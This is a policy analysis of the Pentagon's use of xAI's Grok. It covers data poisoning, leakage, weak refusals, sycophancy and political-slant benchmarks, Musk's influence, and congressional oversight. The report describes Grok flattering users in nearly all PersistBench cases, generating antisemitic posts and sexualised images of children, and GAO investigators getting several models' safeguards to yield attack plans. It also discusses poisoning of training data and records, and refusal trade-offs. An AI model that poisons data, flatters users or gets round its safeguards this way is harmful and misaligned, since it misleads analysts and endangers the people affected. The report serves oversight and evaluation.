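Poisoned data can enter a model at two points, the first of which is training. Models are especially susceptible when their training text comes from public sources, as GAO explained in an earlier technology assessment, though developers can filter and curate the text first. xAI has trained Grok on posts from X, where almost anyone can publish. That may be one reason reviewers found Grok more susceptible, but the passages quoted from the newspaper contain no explanation.

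Damage done to a model during training is hard to find because it is stored among the model's billions of weights. A model could answer well on most subjects but badly on one that an attacker cares about. General tests would probably not reveal this unless they happened to cover that subject.

False data can also reach a model through the records it looks up to answer a question. If an enemy plants a false report about a radar station, Grok may repeat it in a summary, as a human analyst might. But with Grok, the same report could affect hundreds of answers in a day before anyone notices it.

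Corrupted classified data would probably reach a model today mainly when the model looks up records, because the Pentagon cannot yet train models on classified data in commercial data centres. If the Pentagon later trains models on this data in its own centres, deleting a false record will no longer be enough to undo the harm.

### Leaks and weak refusals

Grok's best-known leak came to light in August 2025, when hundreds of thousands of users' conversations were found in Google's search results. A classified network would prevent this because public search engines cannot reach it. But a model could still show secret information to someone on the same network who is not authorized to see it. Preventing that depends mostly on the permissions in the software around the model.

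A model can also reveal information in the wrong context. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests models that remember facts about their users, includes a test for this kind of leakage. Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed 52% of the cases on its first attempt. In a military system, a similar mistake might put a detail from one compartment of intelligence into a report meant for a wider group. A user cleared for both might not notice.

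A model with weak refusals helps with requests it should turn down. In February 2025 Vox reported that Grok had given users advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks. Giving the public such advice is dangerous, but the armed forces lawfully plan attacks, and a model that declined every question about explosives would be useless to a bomb disposal unit. The Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse.

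Refusals still matter on a military network because they could slow down a user with access who wants help with an illegal search or with stealing secrets. The risk is greater if the model can act as an agent, because it could then carry out a harmful task instead of only describing it. But refusals do little to stop a determined insider, and access controls and records of each user's activity would protect the network better.

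### What isolation from the internet changes

Isolation is the Pentagon's most effective protection against some of these problems and does little about others.

| Worry | What isolation reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Very little | The model brings its habits with it |
| Manipulation | Direct access by outsiders | Misleading text in collected documents, and insiders |
| Corrupted training data | New public data reaching the installed copy | Anything the model learned before installation, or learns before the next update |
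| Corrupted records | Attacks through live web searches | False or outdated records in military databases |
| Leakage | Public exposure and live transfer to the company | Disclosure to the wrong user on the network |
| Weak refusals | Use by the general public | Misuse by people with access |

Updates reach classified networks slowly, which gives military staff a chance to catch changes that make Grok worse before they reach users. The delay also means that when xAI discovers a flaw, users may have to wait for a corrected version.

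### Grok's public failures

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added a line to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the line. NPR covered the episode on 9 July, and the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI five days later.

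In late 2025, users of X began asking Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into sexualised images, and it did. The problem peaked in January 2026 and drew a wider response from governments than Grok's other failures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million such images within days. More than 23,000 of them showed children, according to estimates cited in Warren's letter. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*). Hegseth announced on 12 January, during the scandal, that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks.

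Branch, of Public Citizen, argues that these failures resulted from deliberate choices. xAI marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals, and in February 2025 Musk invited users to post its most "unhinged" output. On this view, the failures are evidence of the company's priorities regardless of which version of Grok a customer buys.

### How far the public product predicts the government version

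Whether a public failure would recur in a military system depends on what caused it. The July 2025 messages apparently came from an instruction that xAI could quickly add or delete. The government version has its own instructions, so that one would not affect it. But the episode raises a question about how carefully xAI checks changes before releasing them, which matters to the Pentagon too.

The image scandal had more to do with which requests xAI allowed and how slowly it responded. Harmful images kept appearing after the first restrictions, according to Branch. A text-only military chatbot could not produce such images. But a buyer might reasonably ask whether xAI, having been slow to fix a visible problem, would quickly fix one that only a few cleared users can see.

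Flaws in the commercial Grok models' weights are the most likely to carry over to the government versions. Stanley described those versions as derivatives of xAI's commercial products, so they presumably share much of their training. Extra training can reduce a flawed behavior, but xAI would have to know about it first.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) suggests that test results for one version of Grok may not apply to another. In November 2025, the study asked models how credible they found an ethnonationalist claim. Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average score of 74.8 and Grok 4 Fast gave it 70, while the slower Grok 4 gave it 24.2, within the range of its competitors. Versions of the Fast models that reason before answering fell in between, at 50.5 and 54. An agency that tested only Grok 4 would have had no warning of how the Fast versions behaved.

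GenAI.mil also offers Grok in a Fast mode, but it is unclear whether that mode uses a model related to those in the study. The study gives the Pentagon a reason to test the exact version and settings that people use, and to retest after each change.

Outsiders trying to judge Grok may also not know which model they are testing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists Grok 4.7 as xAI's current model but cites users who say the company's Grok Bot service runs on an undisclosed model that can change over time. The study therefore recommends testing the labelled version directly, which outsiders cannot do with the government version.

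### How Grok compares with its rivals in tests

*PersistBench* has the clearest public figures on Grok's sycophancy. It tests whether facts about a user in a model's memory lead it to give answers that please that user. The table shows the share of cases in which each model failed on its first attempt and within three attempts.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
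| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 36.0% | 59.0% |

These results fit the GSA's reported complaint that Grok was too compliant, but most of the models in the study failed nearly every case by the third attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, so the weakness is avoidable. The cases were designed to provoke failures, so a 99% failure rate on them does not show how often Grok flatters users in ordinary conversations. xAI has since replaced both Grok models.

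A newer study, *FIGS* (2026), examined sycophancy in models including Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It tested them in conversations with several exchanges, first under ordinary instructions and then under instructions that stressed facts. With the factual instructions, every model broke the study's rules against sycophancy less often, but on a separate set of 110 samples, the models broke two other rules more often. The Pentagon could probably reduce Grok's sycophancy by changing its standing instructions, without waiting for xAI to retrain it, but would need to check how else the model's behavior changed.

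In GAO tests reported in November 2026, the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The models may have differed in how much effort this took, but the result weakens any argument that the Pentagon could have fixed weak refusals by choosing another supplier.

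Gregory Allen, a senior AI adviser at CSIS, told The Wall Street Journal in February that he did not consider Grok and Claude peers across all the capabilities that matter to the Pentagon. xAI and Anthropic have both released new models since then.

Sycophancy scores also don't measure how often Grok hallucinates, or invents facts, when nobody is pushing it towards an answer. That rate may matter more to an analyst who needs a summary of 200 reports. A test on public trivia would only partly measure it, because Maven gives the model records to work from. Testers would need to check whether each statement in a summary matches the records.

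### The replies from xAI and the Pentagon

xAI has responded differently to different failures. After the antisemitic messages in July 2025, it apologised and blamed a change to its code, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Musk accepted that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports. That admission came months before the GSA's similar complaint became public, so xAI cannot easily dismiss the complaint as politically motivated. During the image scandal, Musk and the company largely blamed users at first and brought in broader restrictions only after governments had intervened.

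Advocacy groups that objected to Grok asked the GSA to publish its assessment of the model. When FedScoop asked about their objections in autumn 2025, xAI's automatic reply was "Legacy Media Lies", and the GSA and the White House budget office did not respond.

The main practical answer to the warnings is a separate product for government. Under its 2025 deal with the GSA, xAI lets agencies upgrade to subscriptions that match federal cloud security standards and the Pentagon's Impact Levels. GSA (2025) also said xAI would train staff and help agencies connect the model securely. Neither these measures nor Grok's IL5 clearance for GenAI.mil shows that the model has become less sycophantic or harder to poison.

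The Pentagon's public statements have focused on Grok's usefulness and on having a choice of suppliers. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reports that the Pentagon promised military users of Grok for Government "immediate productivity gains". An unnamed official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building a system that would not tie it to one supplier. Having several models offers some protection, but the official's remarks did not address the concerns that the NSA and the GSA had reportedly raised.

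Little testing of the government version of Grok is public. The GSA's favourable finding on Grok 4 comes from an unnamed official who gave no scores, and xAI has since replaced that model. Lawfare points out that the public cannot examine the government versions of AI models or see their test results. Warren asked Hegseth in March whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process.

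Branch writes that the Department of Energy was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, while the department's inventory listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". The Pentagon has its own procedures, so this does not show that it also started using Grok before finishing such checks.

The Pentagon could publish useful test results without revealing secrets. An outside team could run the public sycophancy tests on the GenAI.mil version of Grok, which handles only unclassified work, and compare its scores with those of the ChatGPT and Gemini versions offered on the same portal. For the classified version, the Pentagon could name the model, describe the kinds of tests it passed and give its error rates, while keeping the test questions secret.

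## Musk's and the administration's political case for Grok

While officials were warning about Grok's reliability, Musk and the Trump administration were accusing its main rival, Anthropic, of left-wing bias. They wanted AI that they considered free of such bias.

### Musk's posts about Anthropic

Musk attacked Anthropic at least twice in the month xAI's agreement became public. On 12 February 2026, eleven days before the news broke, he replied on X to Anthropic's announcement that it had raised $30 billion. "Your AI hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men," he wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil'*. He called this "misanthropic and evil" and told the company to fix it. The reply had at least a million views within hours, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*.

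Musk posted again on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had drawn attention to an earlier version of Claude's "constitution", which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. That version encouraged "consideration of non-Western perspectives". Musk responded that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reported.

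The constitution is weak evidence for that charge. Considering a non-Western perspective does not mean preferring it, and an analyst trying to predict what an Iranian commander will do needs a model that can consider that commander's perspective. OPB also notes that Grok and ChatGPT have guiding instructions, so xAI has made choices about values too. Musk owned a competing supplier when he wrote both posts.

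### The argument for neutral military AI

There is a more persuasive case for Grok than the one in Musk's posts. Officers who ask a model for a summary usually have no time to read all the source material. If training has taught the model to soften facts about some groups and stress them about others, the officers will get a distorted picture, even though any single answer may look reasonable.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When asked to criticise Christianity, the model produced a long list of harms, but when then asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique of particular doctrines and movements. Either answer could be defended alone, but an analyst who studies militant religious groups needs the same frankness about each religion.

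Buying several models won't correct a slant they all share. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) paired Claude with Grok because most leading models lean left. The Pentagon could likewise use Grok as a second opinion. But this argument supports using Grok alongside Claude, and it is weaker if Grok replaces Claude.

The administration also wants models that do not refuse lawful military tasks. That demand is about obeying the user, and a model with any political leaning can meet it.

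### From "woke AI" to the ban on "tuning"

Trump signed an executive order on AI bias, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced contracts with xAI and three rivals. The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

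All of Trump's examples were of left-wing bias. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another had refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, although it celebrated those of other races. A third had generated the claim that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump did not name the models, but the first example resembles a well-known failure of Google's Gemini, which the Pentagon later chose as the first model on GenAI.mil.

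The neutrality rule applies to right-wing bias as well. It has a large gap, because a supplier can comply by disclosing its ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the model's standing instructions. A company could therefore openly build in a viewpoint.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He exempted national security systems, a legal category that includes classified military systems, but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The order's requirements therefore probably cover Grok on GenAI.mil but not Grok in Maven on Secret networks.

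In January, Hegseth went further in a strategy memo. He rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and made no exception for classified systems. On 12 January he presented the policy at SpaceX's launch site in Texas, where Musk introduced him. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that "Department of War AI will not be woke" and that he wanted "war ready weapons and systems, not chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge".

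Hegseth did not define "tuning", and every commercial chatbot has been tuned. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, train it to give the kind they prefer, and write instructions for it. Making a model more neutral also takes tuning. Phan and colleagues trained a small Chinese model, Qwen3-14B, to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike, using about 500 prompts for balanced language and 500 for equal helpfulness. Its average score on their test rose from 36% to 78%, higher than any leading model they tested. A buyer therefore has to judge a model by its answers rather than by whether it has been tuned.

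### The objectivity benchmarks

Hegseth's memo provided for such a judgement. It gave CDAO 90 days to set "benchmarks for model objectivity", which would be a primary criterion for buying models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, so that buyers can compare models on the same terms. Hegseth did not specify the subjects, the scoring method or a pass mark.

The deadline for the objectivity benchmarks was 9 April 2026. An expert quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called it "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". No benchmarks appear to have become public by early December. CDAO may have finished them and kept them internal, in which case suppliers and the public cannot tell what counts as objective.

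In March, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a system for testing AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Such a system could run an objectivity benchmark, but someone would still have to write the questions and decide which answers were objective.

In October the Pentagon took a different approach, relying on documents from suppliers. John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent buyers standard contract language and templates for applying Trump's two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers must get enough information from a supplier to decide whether its model complies, and they can adapt the contract language to the risk of each purchase.

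Vought's rules set minimum requirements for both civilian and military buyers. A supplier must provide its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the supplier's own bias tests. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticised this reliance on suppliers' self-evaluation and the weak scrutiny of existing contracts. xAI's first Pentagon contract is one of these, since it predates the rules.

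Nine months after Hegseth promised to judge models on their truthfulness, the Pentagon had published a process for collecting paperwork, but no test of truthfulness. No public record shows that Grok had to pass one.

### Two complaints in one word

In his speech, Hegseth said he would reject models with "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". That phrase combines a complaint about a model's politics with one about its supplier's contract, although the two problems have different causes and remedies. Trump also linked them when he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" during the dispute over its terms, as quoted in Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026).

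| | Political slant in answers | Supplier's limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A model criticises one party's policies more harshly than the other's | A contract forbids fully autonomous weapons |
| Source | Training data, human ratings and standing instructions | Contract or usage policy |
| How a buyer can check | Ask matched questions about both sides | Read the terms |
| Remedy | Retrain the model or change its instructions | Renegotiate or find another supplier |

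Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons belong in the last column. Dropping both would not have changed Claude's answers about taxes or abortion. A model with strong political views could also come with no limits on military use.

A model can become more politically neutral by refusing to take sides on issues such as abortion. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, wrote in Nextgov that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had come close to political neutrality by repeatedly refusing to give opinions. But a model that refuses to help plan a lawful strike is less useful to the military. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle uncovered, could therefore conflict with the administration's wish for neutral models unless training separates the two kinds of refusal.

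The Pentagon's choice of suppliers suggests that it cared more about limits on use than about political slant. In June 2026, The Washington Post found that OpenAI's model gave the most one-sidedly left-wing answers of the six it tested. ChatGPT still joined GenAI.mil at the end of August, Vincent reported. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The military version of ChatGPT may have different instructions from the tested model, but the Pentagon has published no evidence that it is less slanted.

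### How the models compare in tests

Findings about political slant depend on how researchers measure it. One method is to ask ordinary people. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models, Harrison (2025) reports. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

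For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post asked six newer models the questions from that study. The more than two dozen questions covered subjects such as the death penalty and campaign spending. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. Grok gave more purely right-wing answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-wing answers even more often.

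An Anthropic spokesperson objected that people do not normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. That is a fair criticism of the 30-word limit, but every model had the same limit, and Gemini still presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

In 2025, Anthropic compared models for even-handedness, using AI to grade thousands of their answers. Although Anthropic had an interest in the result, Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than its own models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*.

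*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead of direct questions. It put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, and increased the pressure to take a side at each stage. Three AI judges, versions of Grok, Claude and GPT, scored the values in the answers from −100 for entirely conservative to +100 for entirely liberal. Models from all three families were also tested, which could have biased the scores, although the judges largely agreed with one another.

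| Test | Grok | Claude | OpenAI's model | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: even-handedness, where higher is better | 96% | 94–95% | 89% | 97% |
| Washington Post, 2026: answers with only left-wing arguments | 40% | 43% | 80% | 7% |
| PoliticsBench, 2026: average score, where positive is liberal | −7.8 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 28.4 |

Grok and Claude scored almost the same on the first two tests. The Washington Post's percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case the two models' scores differ by one answer.

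Measured from zero, PoliticsBench seems to show a bigger difference, with Grok close to the centre and Claude on the left. But zero is not neutral on this scale, because a deliberately balanced answer that Khetan and Khetan gave their judges scored an average of 15.5. Measured from 15.5, Claude was the closest of the eight models to balance, and Grok was about 23 points to the right of that point, as far as Meta's Llama was to the left. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average did not differ significantly from zero. The paper also gives a second, more conservative figure for Grok of −22.7.

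How evenly Grok treats political subjects also depends on the version. Phan and colleagues gave models matched prompts about subjects such as socialism and capitalism, then scored whether the two answers were equally helpful and used equally fair language. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the leading models, at 67.5%, but the newer Grok 4.3 had the worst, at 48.4%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 57%. The scores measure how equally a model treats the two sides, not which side it favours. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, but the researchers found that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

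The same version of Grok can land on different sides of the political spectrum depending on the test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, asking each question three times. On one quiz, Grok scored clearly further to the right than in earlier tests, but on the other it came out as an "establishment liberal". Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer.

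The administration is therefore right that most leading models lean left on American politics. The tests do not support singling out Claude, which was less slanted than OpenAI's model in all three comparisons in the table. They also do not show that Grok is reliably neutral.

Musk's claim that Claude hates particular groups needs another kind of test, in which researchers make a model choose repeatedly between outcomes for different groups and work out how much weight its choices give to each group's lives. When Phan and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B this way before retraining it, its choices gave less weight to the lives of every non-white group than to those of white people. This result is not evidence about Claude, but it shows that racial bias in a language model need not run in the direction Musk described.

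It is also unclear how much this matters in military work. The tests put questions about domestic politics to public versions of the models, while most of Grok's possible military tasks involve reports, records and supplies. A slant could affect an assessment of an extremist movement, but is unlikely to change a forecast of spare parts. Vought similarly said that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

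Grok and its rivals all have problems with truthfulness. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### Changes to Grok that matched Musk's views

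The best-documented case of Musk changing Grok's opinions dates from July 2025, the same month Grok made antisemitic posts. A user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to "fix" it in the morning. According to Brookings, he released a new version the next day that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning that people have too few children to keep the population steady. Musk often warns about falling birth rates.

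The New York Times asked the May and July 2025 versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. The Brookings researchers thought the shift most likely came from fine-tuning, the extra training a company gives a model after its main training.

The evidence from 2026 is weaker. In The Washington Post's test, Grok took a purely right-wing position on transgender rights, although many of its other answers leaned left. The Decoder noted that this matched Musk's public position and suspected a deliberate intervention. That is possible, but a match on one subject could also come from Grok's training data, which includes posts from X.

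xAI says it wants a neutral model. Grok's published instructions in 2025 told it that, when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, it could ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", as quoted by Khetan and Khetan. Supporters could add that Musk was correcting a left-wing answer, and that every AI company decides which answers it wants.

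What most threatens Western civilisation is a matter of opinion. Musk replaced one contested answer with another overnight because he disliked the first. That seems to be the kind of deliberate ideological judgement that Trump's order forbids building into a model. Wirtschafter wrote in March that the Pentagon had not tried to push Grok towards neutrality as a condition of buying it.

The next update could bring a similar change to the Pentagon's classified copy. To catch it, testers could ask the old and new versions the same contested questions and look for answers that changed without new evidence.

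### Musk's interests

Musk had unusually close ties to the government that was buying his model. He spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans, then led the administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency, until May 2025. His company SpaceX is also a major military contractor. Hegseth's January visit came days after SpaceX won a $739 million contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*.

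Hegseth praised Musk, a supplier to his department, in his speech to SpaceX's staff. He said that winning required a new playbook and that "Elon wrote it", and he promised to clear away bureaucracy "Elon style, preferably with a chainsaw". He also thanked Musk for bringing Grok to GenAI.mil. The concern is that officials who admire a supplier, and whose president owes him a political debt, may examine his product less strictly or welcome his attacks on a competitor.

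The obvious reply is that xAI did not get special terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. Musk was out of favour then, because he and Trump had fallen out publicly the month before. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) described Hegseth's January visit to SpaceX as further evidence that the two had reconciled. Hegseth also thanked Google in his speech there. In May 2026, seven other companies joined SpaceX on the Pentagon's list for classified networks.

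This reply makes a convincing case that xAI did not need Musk's connections to get Pentagon work, because companies without them got the same kind of work. It is less convincing as evidence that the Pentagon examined Grok as carefully as the other companies' models. Equal award ceilings don't show how thoroughly each model was tested, and a former defence employee had called xAI a late addition to the 2025 awards. No public evidence shows that Musk's donations or his time in government secured the February agreement, and xAI's acceptance of terms that Anthropic had refused is enough to explain it.

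In 2025 the libertarian magazine Reason objected to ideological bias in all four companies' models and found Anthropic and xAI "particularly concerning" (Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*).

Musk's business interests could also affect Grok's answers after the purchase. If a planner asked Grok to compare satellite networks for a unit in the Pacific, even a slight preference for the one sold by Musk's SpaceX could influence a large contract without the planner noticing. Google and Amazon sell cloud services to the military, so the same concern applies to their models. The Pentagon could test for this by giving each model the same comparison twice, with the companies' names swapped the second time, and checking whether it still recommends the same product.

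## What Congress and the courts can check

The public cannot read xAI's agreement, but several bodies outside the Pentagon's chain of command can demand to see it. Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, and some of their staff have security clearances. Government auditors and federal judges can also examine secret records. How closely the agreement is checked depends largely on whether any of them chooses to demand the records.

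### Who can demand the records

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services committees of the House and Senate | Contracts, budgets and classified briefings | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | The majority party controls subpoenas |
| Intelligence committees | How intelligence agencies use AI | The same | They have less say over military strikes |
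| Pentagon inspector general | Most of the department's records | Documents, and testimony from people outside government | The defence secretary can halt some investigations |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records and some company records | Records, if necessary by going to court | It can recommend changes but not order them |
| Military lawyers and testers | The system itself | Changes before the military uses a weapon | They work for the Pentagon |

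The armed services committees write the yearly defence authorisation act, which sets military policy, and can use it to require the Pentagon to report on a subject. Republicans had a majority in both chambers in 2026, so a Democrat on one of the committees could ask the Pentagon to hand over its agreement with xAI but could not force it to.

The law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, which would include analysts' use of Grok at agencies such as the NSA. Oversight of military strikes belongs mainly to the armed services committees. If Grok is used both to read intercepts and to choose targets, two sets of committees would oversee it, and each may see only part of how it is used.

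The inspector general reports to Congress as well as to Hegseth. The Inspector General Act of 1978 allows the defence secretary, on national security grounds, to stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, but he must then give Congress the reasons. This power could easily cover an inquiry into how Grok helps with targeting. Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, which could make a successor more cautious.

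GAO has already tested the public version of Grok, but it is unclear whether GAO can examine xAI's records. Large "other transaction" prototype agreements, such as xAI's July 2025 award, normally contain a clause that lets GAO examine the company's records, though a senior contracting official can waive it. The February agreement may be a different type.

Inside the Pentagon, military lawyers must check that a new weapon is legal before the armed forces acquire it. This review probably doesn't cover Grok because Grok is not itself a weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office reports to Congress on how systems perform in realistic conditions, but this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

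Maven is now a program of record, which gives Congress a regular budget item to question. But that item won't necessarily show what the Pentagon pays for Grok or on what terms.

### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has asked the most detailed public questions about the agreement. In September 2025, she had objected to xAI's first Pentagon contract, partly because she suspected that Musk was benefiting improperly from his time in government, according to her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access* (2026).

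On 15 March 2026, about three weeks after news of the classified agreement broke, Warren asked Hegseth for a copy. She also requested all the Pentagon's communications about it with Musk or xAI's staff, including text messages and meeting notes. She asked how the Pentagon would protect against leaks and data poisoning, and whether it had required fixes for the problems that the NSA, the GSA and its own head of responsible AI had reportedly raised. She also asked what would stop Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions if it was going into critical operational systems. She gave Hegseth until 30 March to respond and requested unclassified answers as far as possible, since members cannot discuss classified ones in public.

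Warren wrote again on 6 July, after the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies. This time she asked for all eight contracts in full, including changes that either side proposed during the talks. She asked how xAI's February wording differed from the new terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked which AI tools the military used to select targets, how it checked their results, and how it compared different suppliers' models for the same task. She asked about bulk data on Americans as well, and set a deadline of 20 July for answers.

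The March letter seems to have produced little. In a July letter, Warren complained that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. No answer to that letter appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have briefed some members in private, but Warren's complaint suggests that she had not seen the terms by July.

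The Pentagon could have reasons to resist parts of these requests. Drafts from the negotiations may contain companies' commercial secrets, and a full account of targeting software would help an enemy. Neither reason justifies withholding the final agreement from a committee that handles secret material every week. But Warren's party was in the minority, so Hegseth could miss her deadlines without facing a subpoena.

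### The defence bill for 2027

Even without the contracts, Congress can pass laws limiting what the military does with AI. Its main opportunity in 2026 was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act in June by 18 votes to 9 (*SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In July the House passed a separate $1.15 trillion version, mainly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). A Senate vote to begin debate on 14 July failed because it got 50 votes to 46 and needed 60 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026).

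In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 12 November, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that members were still fighting over the bill's contents. The bill appears not to have become law by early December. This is late but not unusual, since the two chambers typically vote on a compromise text in December or January.

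The Senate committee's draft would go further on AI than any current law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that the draft's section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. The section would therefore probably apply to Grok in Maven, while the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons probably does not. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, meaning they can supervise the system, step in or stop it, and understand the situation in which it operates. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into two risk levels, test them in realistic conditions and train staff to question or override their results.

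The Arms Control Association reports that systems would also have to record the data and logic behind the selection of a target. For a language model, this could be the most useful requirement. After a mistaken strike, investigators would need to know what the officer asked, which reports Maven gave the model and what the model answered. Without those records, they may be unable to tell whether the model invented something or repeated an error in its sources. The investigation of the school strike in Minab shows why such details matter. By July, according to Just Security, reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, but the Pentagon had not publicly completed its inquiry.

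A separate database would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House's bill also contains a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so this provision is more likely than most to survive negotiations. Neither database would necessarily be public.

The Senate committee's draft would ban three uses of AI: deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. The last two resemble the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract. But the Arms Control Association found the surveillance language less specific than that in rival Democratic proposals, and said the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

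If Congress banned a particular use of AI, xAI's agreement would not need to be renegotiated, because "all lawful use" would no longer include that use. The standard therefore gives Congress more influence over suppliers' contracts than it may seem to, provided that Congress passes clear laws. A vague law on surveillance would leave the Pentagon to decide what the law prohibited.

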